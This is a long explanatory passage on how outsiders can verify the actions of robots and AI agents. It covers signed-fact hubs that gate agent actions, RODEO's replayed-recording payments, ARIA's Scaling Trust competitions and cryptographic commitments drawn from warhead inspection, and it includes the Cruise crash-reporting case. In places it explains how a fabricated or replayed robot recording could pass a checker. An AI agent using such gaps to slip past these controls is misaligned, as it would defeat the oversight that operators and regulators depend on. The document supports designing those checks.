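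The odds calculation needs an estimate of how often each source misleads, but a 1982 analysis by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease does not. They asked how many liars a group can tolerate when nobody knows who the liars are, and called this the Byzantine generals problem.

The classical answer is that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars. The same minimum applies when messages can be delayed indefinitely, and the reason is easier to see in that case. Up to f of the n witnesses may never answer, so the group can't wait for more than n − f answers. But the silent witnesses may be honest and slow, which would mean all f liars are among those who answered. That leaves n − 2f honest answers, which must outnumber the f false ones, so n must be greater than 3f. Tolerating one liar takes four witnesses, and tolerating two takes seven.

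An insurer can often manage with fewer witnesses. If it alone makes the decision and all honest witnesses answer before a deadline, the honest witnesses only need to outnumber the liars. Tolerating f liars then takes 2f + 1 witnesses, which is three for one liar and five for two.

The smaller number is also enough when several parties have to reach the same verdict, provided that messages arrive within a known time and everyone signs their statements. Without signatures, a dishonest building owner could tell the insurer that the parcel arrived and the customer that it didn't. If the insurer and the customer then compared the answers they had received, neither could tell whether the owner had given two different answers or the other was misreporting the owner's answer. Signed statements would prove that the owner had given both answers.

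All these numbers are based on the assumption that honest witnesses saw the same event and would describe it the same way. A camera with a blocked view or a robot with a wrong map therefore has to count towards f, even if nobody has falsified its report.

They also assume that witnesses fail independently. Suppose an insurer has five witnesses: three cameras from one vendor, the lift and the recipient. In theory, this group can tolerate two false accounts. But if a bad update sets the wrong time on all three cameras, or someone with the vendor's password replaces the footage, three false accounts outnumber two true ones. The cameras therefore count as one witness against these threats, though they still count as three against a dirty lens. In Austin, the school district owned the bus video and Waymo owned the record of the remote-assistance exchange, so these were two separate witnesses.

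### Signed facts from separate institutions

Someone still has to question the witnesses and act on the answers. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes handing this to software, on the model of a controlled drug that a doctor can prescribe only after separate institutions have confirmed separate facts. An AI agent may plan as it likes, but it can't carry out a high-risk action by itself:

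1. The agent declares the action. A central hub issues a random identifier for it and lists the facts that someone must confirm.
2. The agent asks a separate institution about each fact. The institution signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times and applies a fixed rule. It refuses unless the rule permits the action.
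4. If the action is allowed, the hub performs it or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

In one example, an agent tries to release new software. The hub allows this only if the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, two reviewers approved it, and a scan found no serious security flaws. Three services supply and sign these facts. In the parcel case, the building operator could sign that the sixth floor is open to robots, and the machine provider could sign that this robot has no unresolved fault. The identifier would give the parties the shared job number they otherwise lack.

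All of these signatures come before the action. Afterwards, only the hub signs a receipt for the completed action, and no outside institution confirms the result. This is tolerable for software, which the hub can release itself. But if a robot delivered a parcel, the hub's receipt would depend on the robot's report.

A false receipt could also cause errors in later actions that depend on it. In the prescribing example, a prescription for a transferred patient requires a receipt showing that the patient's medical records were released. If payment for a delivery similarly required a receipt, a completion code from a jammed tray could trigger the payment.

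Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub verifies who signed a fact but not whether it is true, and that a fact can change between the check and the action. A proof-of-concept program has been public since May 2026. The natural extension for robots, which the published model doesn't include, would be a second round of signatures in which the building and the recipient sign what they observed before the hub closes the job.

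### Payment by recorded proof

RODEO goes further towards checking the result. Groshev and Castelló Ferrer tested it with a real robot in a university laboratory. Its rules run on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers so that no single party can secretly rewrite it. When someone left rubbish in the laboratory, the organisation created a job and locked up 100 tokens as payment. The robot drove to the rubbish, picked it up, showed it to a smart bin's camera and dropped it in. It then submitted a recording of its movements and sensor data as proof.

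A script on a local server tested the proof by replaying the recording in a simulator at three times normal speed. It checked whether the robot had stopped in the right places, moved its arm, and opened its gripper at the bin, and whether the recording contained the bin's success message. If the script accepted the proof, the ledger paid the robot. If not, the organisation got its tokens back. The robot spent its earnings on battery charging, at 200 tokens a session.

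Over three days in September 2025, the robot completed 51 cleaning jobs and 8 charging jobs. The median cleaning job took 3.2 minutes, and the verdict took another 1.1 minutes. According to the published figures, rewards for 51 jobs minus the cost of 8 charges should have added 3,500 tokens to the robot's wallet, but the balance rose by only 2,100, from 2,000 to 4,100. Fourteen unpaid cleaning jobs would explain the difference exactly, but Groshev and Castelló Ferrer report no rejected proofs.

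They report no attempts to cheat the script either, so the trial is evidence that honest proofs can pass, but not that the script would reject false ones. They concede that fabricated messages on the robot or an old recording could pass the script's check, and suggest signing the recordings in hardware.

A simpler fix would have been for the smart bin to also report directly to the server. The bin was a separate device that had observed the result, but the server received its message only as part of the robot's own recording. With a direct report, an invented recording would have had no matching message from the bin. The laboratory's motion-capture cameras, which tracked positions from outside the robot, could have checked the robot's route in the same way.

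The organisation also used its own server to determine whether it had to pay for cleaning and to check its own evidence about the electricity it had sold to the robot. That does no harm in an experiment with tokens that have no outside value, but in a commercial building the operator would want somebody else to run the script.

### Shared ledgers for robot swarms

A swarm doesn't need a single judge if many robots observe the same thing. In earlier work by Castelló Ferrer, Volker Strobel and Marco Dorigo, simulated robots crossed a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on which colour was more common. Some robots gave false votes. The swarm recorded its votes on a shared ledger, where a program identified inconsistent robots and excluded them.

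This works because each robot can inspect the floor and enough of the robots are honest. But a parcel delivery usually involves one robot that visits a corridor once. Twenty votes in the ledger may also amount to only one independent source of evidence if every robot in the swarm belongs to the same operator and runs the same software.

The computers that maintain a ledger agree on what somebody submitted and in what order. They have no view of the floor or the parcel, so in all three designs the decision about the physical event comes from somewhere else:

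| Proposal | Who decides that the event occurred | On what basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salfeld-Nebgen | Separate institutions for the facts beforehand; the hub for the action itself | Signed statements, then the hub's own receipt |
| Groshev and Castelló Ferrer | A script on the local server | The robot's recording, which includes the bin's message |
| Swarm ledgers | The robots, through a voting rule | Their own sensor readings |

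None of them would settle the parcel dispute as they stand, although RODEO comes closest because it at least calls for evidence of the result. Its script would be much more useful if it used separate recordings from the robot, the lift and the corridor camera, and if a party with no stake in the payment ran it.

### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

The British agency ARIA is spending nearly £50 million on Scaling Trust, a programme to help AI agents deal securely with one another in the digital and physical worlds. Most of the programme concerns negotiation and security between agents, but part addresses physical evidence directly.

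The first of the programme's three tracks is the Arena, a series of open competitions. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) gives it an initial prize pool of £8 million, with £250,000 shared each quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season. Agents score points for completing a task and for obeying their security rules, while opposing teams try to make them break those rules. Some challenges will involve physical equipment.

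The second track pays for open-source tools. One planned component would turn the record of what an agent did into a short, convincing report that the agent's user can verify. It is the most relevant to the parcel case, but ARIA expects to concentrate on two others, one for negotiation between agents and one for designing security protocols.

The third track, fundamental research, includes the questions about authentic sensor readings and claimed manufacturing processes. ARIA also asks how an agent could tell whether someone has tampered with a biological sample. It wants to use physical and biological properties as a basis for trust. An existing example is the physically unclonable function, which uses tiny random differences between chips to give each one a response that is very hard to copy. Such a chip could tie a digital identity to one robot, as long as nobody moved the chip to another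 robot. ARIA (2026) has told applicants that detecting faults in machinery and monitoring buildings and bridges also fall within this part of the track.

The February 2026 call offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million. ARIA expected to fund four to six teams working on tools, three research centres, and four to twelve further research teams. It has since opened a rolling call. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October 2026 as the first cut-off and 30 November as the date applicants will hear the outcome.

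ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists 14 short exploratory projects that ran from December 2025 to February 2026, before the main funding. Several concern problems in the parcel example. Mary Maller of Inversed Tech led one on digital identity for AI systems with bodies, and Suet Lee of Autodiscovery led one on measuring physical interaction among robots. Another, at the University of Cambridge, surveyed ways to make supply-chain data cryptographically verifiable. The list marks all 14 as completed but gives no findings. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro describes his team's project on contracts between AI agents that don't trust each other, which is more about making agreements than checking deliveries.

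The programme's measures of success are a real-world demonstration of its tools, confidence that people can trust them, and significant use by industry, none of which it has achieved yet. The Arena, which is supposed to supply much of the test evidence, is behind its original schedule. It was due to be live by the fourth quarter of 2026 according to the February call, and to launch in the third quarter according to a later request for a building partner. ARIA is now building it with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design and expects to open it in early 2027.

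## Checking without exposing trade secrets or bystanders

An investigator who collected every record of the parcel delivery would also learn a lot that has nothing to do with it. A competitor could learn from the robot's logs how its software plans a route, and a thief could learn which faults make it stop. The building's records show when doors unlock and which corners the cameras miss. The corridor footage shows who works on the sixth floor and who visits them, and none of those people agreed to its use as evidence.

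These are good reasons to withhold data, but an operator with something to hide can give the same ones. If the operator chooses the extracts, the checker will see only those that fit the operator's account. The checker needs footage of the lobby to discover that a receptionist carried the parcel up, but nothing in the delivery report gives a reason to ask for it.

Arms-control researchers have worked on a harder version of this problem for decades. A nuclear inspector has to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one.

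### Commit now, reveal later

A commitment lets the operator fix a record today without showing it to anybody. A simple one is

c = H(r || e)

Here e is the log entry, r is a long random number that the operator keeps secret, and H is a hash function. The operator deposits c with an outsider. To open the commitment later, the operator gives r and e to the checker, who recalculates c. If the entry has been altered, the result will not match the deposited value.

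The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if an entry can only be "floor 5" or "floor 6", anyone who has the entry's hash can hash both and see which one matches.

Opening single entries also requires a small change to the tamper-evident log. In the version with four parcel entries, each hash covers the entry itself, so anyone checking e₂ against a lodged h₄ must also see e₃ and e₄. If the operator chains the commitments instead, using hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || cᵢ), it can hand over the whole list of commitments, which look like random numbers, and open only c₂.

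Suppose the robot commits to one record for each minute of the day, 1,440 in all. After a complaint, the inspector asks for the five minutes from 14:05 and another five drawn at random. The operator opens ten records, less than 1% of the day. The inspector must choose the minutes, and only after the operator has lodged all the commitments. The parties also need to agree in advance that if the operator says it has lost r for a requested minute, such as 14:07, this counts against it as heavily as a damaging record would. Otherwise, the easiest way for the operator to hide a damaging record would be to lose r.

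*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies the idea to weapon inventories. Each warhead has a "passport" of chained commitments, and countries periodically challenge one another to open past entries. The design combines hash functions from the American SHA and Russian GOST families, partly so that neither side has to rely on the other's cryptography.

### Checking that a human gave the order

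Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a similar inspection for armed robots. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. Such a treaty is hard to verify because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine running different software. Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and thought states would find the attempt far too intrusive. They proposed checking after an attack that a human had selected the target and ordered the shot:

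1. The control console saves the period up to and including the order. The record includes what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander.
2. The state keeps this record. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores only a hash of the record and the time of the order.
3. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot, and stores its time and a hash of the weapon's own data. It also receives the console's hash over the communications link.
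4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically download the hashes and check that the boxes work.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record, and the state reveals selected details that the organisation can check against the hash.

The order must be timestamped before the shot, so the clocks in the two boxes have to agree to within the delay between the order and the shot. The console's hash in the weapon's box also shows that the console and the weapon were in contact. To fake human control, a state would need a false video ready at about the moment the weapon fired.

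An authentic order doesn't show that anyone exercised judgement, because someone who presses "fire" whenever the software suggests a target would also produce authentic orders. Gubrud and Altmann want the treaty to require commanders to have enough information to identify a lawful target without relying on the machine's assessment. The saved video could help an inspector decide whether a commander had that information.

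*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) argues that inspectors can verify human control even if states never open their software to them, and suggests a quota of routine random inspections. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) argues that secure records can help prove human control of attacks by armed uncrewed vehicles. Altmann counts about 40 countries that now have armed uncrewed aircraft, so a treaty organisation would have many recording devices to inspect.

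According to another article in Lawfare, which also published Altmann's, traditional verification tracks the production and purchase of special materials and equipment, whereas a simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming skills. That is a good argument for checking how weapons are used instead of counting parts, but it is also a problem for the glass boxes, because a home-made drone wouldn't have one.

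No scheme of this kind can open a record that was never made. The box on the weapon partly solves this problem because it would record a shot that had no matching order, but an unregistered weapon leaves no record of the shot or the order. If the parcel robot's recorder missed a collision, a corridor camera or an injured person has to establish when it happened. The inspector can then demand the record for that minute, and a missing record, or one showing an uneventful journey, would contradict the outside evidence.

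Civil operators could adopt the scheme more easily than armies. If Waymo had lodged a cryptographic commitment to every remote-assistance exchange, federal investigators could have read the one from 12 January and checked whether anyone had altered it, without seeing any others.

### Instruments that both sides must trust

Sometimes the checker wants its own measurement, and each side may then distrust the instrument. Suppose an insurer wants a factory sensor that reports only whether a robot entered a forbidden zone. The factory's owner fears that the sensor will secretly record the production process, and the insurer fears that the owner has rigged it to report "no" every time.

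In nuclear inspections, the checks that address these fears are called certification and authentication. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes certification as the host's check that a device gives away no secrets, and authentication as the inspector's check that it works as designed and shows real measurements. The two checks conflict because an inspector who takes the device home for testing could add a transmitter, and a host who keeps it could replace its software.

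The usual compromise is an information barrier, a device that measures everything but displays only a green or red light. Some of these devices test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but a host who knows the thresholds also knows which substitutes will pass. Other devices compare the object with a template, a reference object that both sides accept as genuine. Both designs normally depend on electronics that somebody could tamper with.

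Random selection reduces the need for trust. The factory's owner could supply ten identical sensors, from which the insurer picks one at random to install and takes the other nine apart. If the owner rigged one sensor, the insurer has a 1 in 10 chance of installing it. If the owner rigged two or more, the insurer will dismantle at least one of them. The installed sensor, which has been exposed to the factory's secrets, never has to leave the site.

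### Comparing objects without measuring them

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid collecting the secret measurement. They modeled their method on the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to show Bob that both hold the same number, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob counts the marbles in nine pairs to check that she was honest. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, and Bob has learned almost nothing about what that number was.

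For warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. A beam passes through the object and strikes an array of detectors behind it. Thick or dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a picture of the design. To hide this picture, the host preloads each detector with the complement of the count it expects:

N_pre + N_exp = N_max

Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, give N_max as 5,000 for simulations published the year before. The other numbers here are invented:

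| Detector position | Preload (secret) | Count from the object (secret) | Total the inspector sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behind a thick part | 3,500 | 1,500 | About 5,000 |
| Behind a thin part | 1,000 | 4,000 | About 5,000 |
| Behind the thick part of a fake | 3,500 | 1,800 | About 5,300 |

Neutrons arrive at random, and a random count with an average of N typically varies by about √N. For an average of 5,000, that is about 71, so roughly two thirds of the detectors should finish with counts between 4,929 and 5,071, whatever the shape of the object. The fake's excess of 300 is more than four times the normal variation.

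The preload must also vary at random. If the host put exactly 3,500 counts in one detector and exactly 1,000 in another, only the counts from the object would vary. The totals would spread by about 39 behind the thick part and 63 behind the thin one, and an inspector who saw enough measurements could work out the shape from the noise.

A dishonest host could preload the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To guard against this, the host must offer two preloaded arrays, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the reference warhead and which on the test item. If one array suits the fake and the other suits the real warhead, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will use each on the wrong item and expose the mismatch. After five rounds, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, assuming each mismatch is large enough to detect.

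The detectors contain no electronics. Each holds tiny droplets of superheated liquid, and a neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2013) used a simulation to test whether such detectors could reveal that lead rings had replaced tungsten ones. With N_max at 1,000 and a test that wrongly failed 5% of valid items, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to keep the chance of missing the swap below 1%.

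### The 2016 experiment

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method with real neutrons in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. Their stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood. They used seven detectors and added up ten exposures of about four minutes each, which gave an N_max of 1,191.

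| Object under the hood | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Same pattern as the reference | Counts scattered around 1,191, about as much as chance predicts |
| Pattern swapped left to right | Easily detected |
| One steel cube added | Detected with very high confidence |
| One steel cube removed | Detected with very high confidence |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | Weak detection (P = 0.013) |

The last result means a valid object would produce a deviation this large about once in 77 tests. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small. They used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so the experiment supports the principle but gives little evidence of how well the method would detect a realistic fake warhead.

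They also calculated a host's chance of escaping detection when the inspector compares ten objects at once, including the reference. If a mismatched test catches a fake 90% of the time, a host who presents nine fakes and prepares matching preloads for them has a 19% chance of escaping. By the same reasoning, the chance is 55% with one fake and one reference, so testing in batches greatly reduces the need for repeat tests.

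Experts at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, examined the protocol in 2014. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) liked the inspector's last-minute choice but found several weaknesses. The method shows only that objects match, so without a trusted reference they could all be empty containers. A small misalignment can reveal the edges of the design. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the detectors show only their preloads. In the example above, the inspector would read 3,500 and 1,000 and learn the whole secret. The inspector would also want to see a fake fail, to be sure that the equipment works, but a failed test exposes part of the preload.

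Tipping the detectors into a box before counting would hide which position each came from, though the spread of the counts might still reveal something. Glaser and Goldston propose a physical commitment as another safeguard. Someone photographs the detectors but leaves the film undeveloped. The host examines the detectors in private and releases them only if they reveal nothing. The inspector then compares them with the photographs to check that the host hasn't swapped any.

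*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later experiment that leaks a small amount of information. The host places a secret filter in the beam along with the object, so inspectors can infer at most the combined mass and composition of the two. This gives them an upper limit for the object, but the limit is useless to them if the filter is thick enough.

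### Why a moving robot is harder

A robot's delivery does not meet most of the conditions the physical method depends on. The host must know the expected measurement beforehand, but a robot meets different people and doors on every trip. The inspector needs to repeat the test with the arrays exchanged, but the delivery happens only once. There is no reference delivery to compare it with, and a robot's position varies by far more than the misalignments that worried the Sandia panel.

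The method suits stationary objects. A laboratory could in principle compare a robot in service with the model it had approved, or a part made by a robot with an approved part, without learning either design. This would show whether the objects matched, but not what the robot had done.

A simple version might use weight. Suppose a robot packs crates with a secret quantity of components, and the buyer wants every crate to match an approved one. The manufacturer supplies sealed counterweights that bring a correct crate to exactly 50 kg. The buyer decides which counterweight goes with which crate but may not weigh a counterweight on its own. The scale would reveal an underfilled crate, but not one topped up with gravel to the correct weight. The nuclear protocol allows for measurements at several angles and neutron energies to catch that kind of substitution.

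### Proofs that reveal only an answer

For a robot's movements, it makes more sense to apply zero-knowledge proofs to the recorded data. The operator would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The robot's sensors sign their readings, and the operator lodges a commitment to them.
2. The checker writes a question as a program, such as "Was the robot in the sixth-floor corridor at any time between 14:00 and 14:10?"
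3. The operator runs the program on the hidden readings and produces a proof that the readings match the commitment, that the signatures are valid and that the program returned "yes".
4. The checker verifies the proof without seeing a single position.

The warhead passport system takes a similar approach, using zk-SNARKs to show that a country has followed treaty rules without revealing classified details. A zk-SNARK is a short proof that a checker can verify without a long exchange of messages.

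Producing the proof is the slow part. Marleau and colleagues estimated in 2015 that proving knowledge of a message with a given hash could take hours or days, and an operator has to prove something similar about its committed records. That estimate is now old, and in February 2026 ARIA described tremendous progress over ten years in programmable cryptography, the family of techniques that includes these proofs. ARIA still judged it impractical for many applications. Neither source estimates the resources needed for a proof about a robot's log, so a buyer would have to ask for a trial on real records.

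The amount of data suggests which proofs will be practical first. The common hash function SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte blocks. Ten minutes of position readings, at ten readings a second and 64 bytes each, fill 6,000 blocks. One uncompressed colour image of two million pixels fills about 94,000. Proving that a single video frame matches its commitment therefore takes about 16 times as much hashing as proving the same for the whole position record, not counting the computation needed to detect a parcel in the frame.

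ARIA considers secure hardware already practical, though with weaker guarantees, and suggests using it when the stakes are lower. A protected chip would read the raw data, run the checker's program and sign the answer. This is another information barrier, and both parties would have the same fears about it as about the red and green lights.

Any error in the readings, including the robot's wrong floor, carries over into the proof. Answering repeated questions also reveals private information. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify one position out of 1,024, so the operator needs to limit how many questions a checker may ask.

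A more basic drawback is that the checker has to know what to ask. Someone looking through footage of a delivery may notice a person lying on the floor, but a program that checks only for a parcel will not report the person. Answer-only proofs are therefore better for routine checks than for investigating an injury.

### Bystanders and the risk of surveillance

Bystanders have less say over the footage than any of the companies. Blurring their faces protects them but changes the image, so it no longer matches its hash. Instead, the camera's owner can divide each frame into tiles and make a separate cryptographic commitment to each one. The owner can then reveal the tiles around the door of office 612 and withhold those that show faces, and the checker can still confirm that the revealed tiles are unaltered.

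Closed tiles in the footage can hide a receptionist carrying the parcel as easily as a passer-by. Someone both sides accept could view the tiles privately and say whether they matter to the dispute. The people shown may also want the footage opened, as someone the robot knocked over probably would.

Even with commitments, someone still has to decide how long to keep footage. Once the owner deletes the images and their random numbers, the remaining commitments reveal practically nothing about anyone, but they also can't settle a dispute. Keeping everything for a year would help with late complaints, but it would mean storing a year of everyone's movements.

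ARIA itself raises the broader objection that making the physical world more verifiable "could invite new attack vectors and new surveillance programs". Better cryptography does not fully answer this. A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the answer, but the answer alone can be harmful. Checking whether an employee was in a corridor at 14:07 is surveillance even if the employer learns only yes or no and never sees the video. If checks become cheaper and more discreet, people may also run many more of them.

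Cameras are also easy to repurpose. Using Austin's school bus cameras to expose Waymo's cars was useful, but the children getting off the bus had no more control over this second use than Waymo did.

For its own competitions, ARIA plans to ban uses that could lead to surveillance and forbid inferences from biometric data, such as faces. It would also require contestants who use human data to track how much their results reveal about individuals. These rules would bind the contestants, but ARIA expects most of the resulting tools to be open source, so a landlord or a police force could use them without agreeing to the rules. A site's owner could at least restrict questions to the machine and its task, and record every question in a log that people in the building can read.

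## Who can demand the evidence and punish false reports

Commitments and private proofs help an outsider only if the operator has to open them. A contract can create that duty between companies, but a pedestrian has no contract with a robotaxi firm and depends on a regulator, the police or a court. The best-documented test of those authorities' powers involved Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors (GM), which left the worst part of a crash out of two federal reports.

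### The Cruise case

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco, knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise soon had evidence of the dragging. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had moved with the woman under it, and by 6:28 a.m. staff had a 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras showing the dragging. These times come from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel to the boards of Cruise and GM, which Cruise (2024) made public. According to the report, more than 100 employees had been told of the dragging before the company briefed officials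 later that morning.

Cruise's managers were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for the whole accident. They showed reporters a video that left out the dragging, and did not correct the story after they had the full one. Their dealings with regulators went as follows:

| Date and time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | On a video call with NHTSA, Cruise tries to play the full video, but the connection fails. Nobody mentions the dragging. |
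| 10:59 a.m. | NHTSA sends a link for uploading the video. |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video. |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its first written report, which omits the dragging. |
| 10 October | Cruise files a second report, which states that there are no updates. |
| 16 October | NHTSA opens a defect investigation. |
| 24 October | California suspends Cruise's permit for driverless cars. |
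| 3 November | Cruise files a third report, which describes the car "pulling the individual forward". |

NHTSA had the video about an hour before it received the first misleading report. Its rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but the report omitted the dragging. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had requested. Cruise had left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he hadn't known about the dragging when he wrote the first report. He decided, without a lawyer's review, that the second needed no changes. Cruise mentioned the dragging in the third report only after GM pressed it to do so.

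California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had more trouble getting the video. Its officials remembered that the footage Cruise showed them on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at that meeting remembered playing the full video, with glitches, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer couldn't determine which account was right. When the DMV asked for all nine camera views, Cruise first showed a longer video from six cameras, without the low front views that showed the dragging most clearly. The officials insisted on the original and received it on 13 October.

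In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and accept at least two years of closer oversight. It then settled a criminal charge for $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms.

Quinn Emanuel and the prosecutors give different accounts of Cruise's intentions. In January 2024, the law firm concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company later accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

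Quinn Emanuel read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but Cruise and GM were its clients and it did not interview any regulators. Its report still includes damaging material, such as second-hand accounts of an employee saying "we dodged a bullet" because the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. The admission is also limited as evidence, because a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, and it doesn't show what any individual intended. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the dragging from that agency but doesn't explain why the written reports stayed wrong for a month.

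Cruise's own raw video exposed the omission, even though Cruise had also written the false account. NHTSA could rely on the video without having a camera of its own, because the footage went against Cruise's interests. But someone had to request the video and watch it to the end, and the DMV's experience suggests that a request should name the cameras and the exact period. If Cruise had cut the last part of the video, investigators would have had to rely on the blood trail and on the firefighters who found the woman pinned under the car.

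The two penalties came to $2 million, but the suspension probably cost Cruise far more. The company laid off much of its staff within two months, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

### What American companies must report

Cruise broke a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It binds a list of named companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving, or that make driver-assistance systems which steer and control speed while a human supervises. They must report a crash on a public road if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds beforehand until the crash ended, and if the crash meets one of these conditions:

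- Within five days, if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag went off. For automated driving, a towed vehicle also counts.
- By the 15th of the following month, for less serious crashes involving automated driving, mainly those that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage.

The previous version required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day and update the report within ten. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA argues that the one-day limit forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often began several days later. It also says most companies contact it immediately after a notable crash anyway. Cruise did so, but its account was incomplete.

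NHTSA estimates that the changes cut the companies' paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. The new total equals about ten full-time jobs across the whole industry, so the workload alone is a weak argument for asking companies to report less.

Another change matters more when several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, because one report of a crash is now enough unless another company has "materially different information". Previously the carmaker, the software developer and the operator might each have had to report the same crash. NHTSA found that the duplicate reports were of little use in investigations and sometimes caused confusion. But a company may not realise that its information differs until it has read the other company's report, and comparing two accounts written separately can expose an omission in either. In the Cruise case, a second company with its own reputation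 to protect pressed for a correction.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains further limits of the published reports. A company must report what it learns, but it doesn't have to seek out more details. A carmaker whose vehicles send it data automatically may therefore report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call, even if its cars crash no more often. Companies also don't have to give their fleet size or mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. Cruise's settlement did require it to report its mileage, number of vehicles and observed traffic violations, so a company that NHTSA had caught had to provide more information than the others.

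The advocacy group Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order, but objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version no longer covers some crashes and does little about underreporting.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a daily fine of as much as $27,874 for each violation. If the violations are related, the total can reach $139,356,994. That maximum is more than 90 times what Cruise paid NHTSA. How far these penalties deter a company depends on its chance of getting caught. NHTSA has no routine way to learn of a crash that a company never reports, so it relies on the police, the press and the public. It learned of two of the four incidents behind its Cruise investigation from social media rather than from Cruise.

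### Orders to answer questions

NHTSA describes the crash reports as a primary source of information about possible defects. To follow up on a report that raises suspicion, it can use its power under federal law to order "any person" to file reports or answer specific questions. "Any person" is broad enough to include a remote-assistance contractor or the owner of a roadside camera. If the agency finds a safety defect, it can order a recall.

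Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin on 3 September 2026. dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA asked how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, and whether it had temporarily fitted controls for a human driver to do so. Fakti.bg's *Американските власти засилват разследването си срещу Tesla* (2026), in Bulgarian, reports that the order demanded sworn answers to 21 questions by the end of the month. Requiring answers under oath makes it harder for a company to blame a false statement on a staff member's misunderstanding.

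NHTSA has these powers so that it can find defects in vehicles. It has no duty to establish who should compensate an injured person, and it can't investigate a robot inside an office building.

### The NTSB and its parties

The NTSB, which is investigating Waymo's school bus violations, can subpoena evidence, but it can't order a recall or fine a company for a dangerous design. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, says its investigations are widely considered the gold standard. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he expects the final report on Waymo to take 12 to 24 months and notes that its recommendations will not be binding. He lists six earlier recommendations to which NHTSA or its parent department gave responses that the NTSB rated unacceptable.

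The NTSB usually makes the companies involved "parties" to an investigation. A party supplies engineers who help collect and interpret the facts, and it can submit its own proposed findings. It may not send lawyers or insurers, and it may not publish information from the investigation without permission. NTSB staff write the analysis, and the board decides the probable cause.

The main argument for this arrangement is that the company may be the only one able to read its machine's data. After a Tesla driver died in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, the NTSB needed Tesla's help to decode what the car had recorded. The agency has only a few hundred employees to cover every form of transport and can't keep an expert on each robotaxi design. A party also learns of a hazard early and can fix it without waiting a year or two for the final report.

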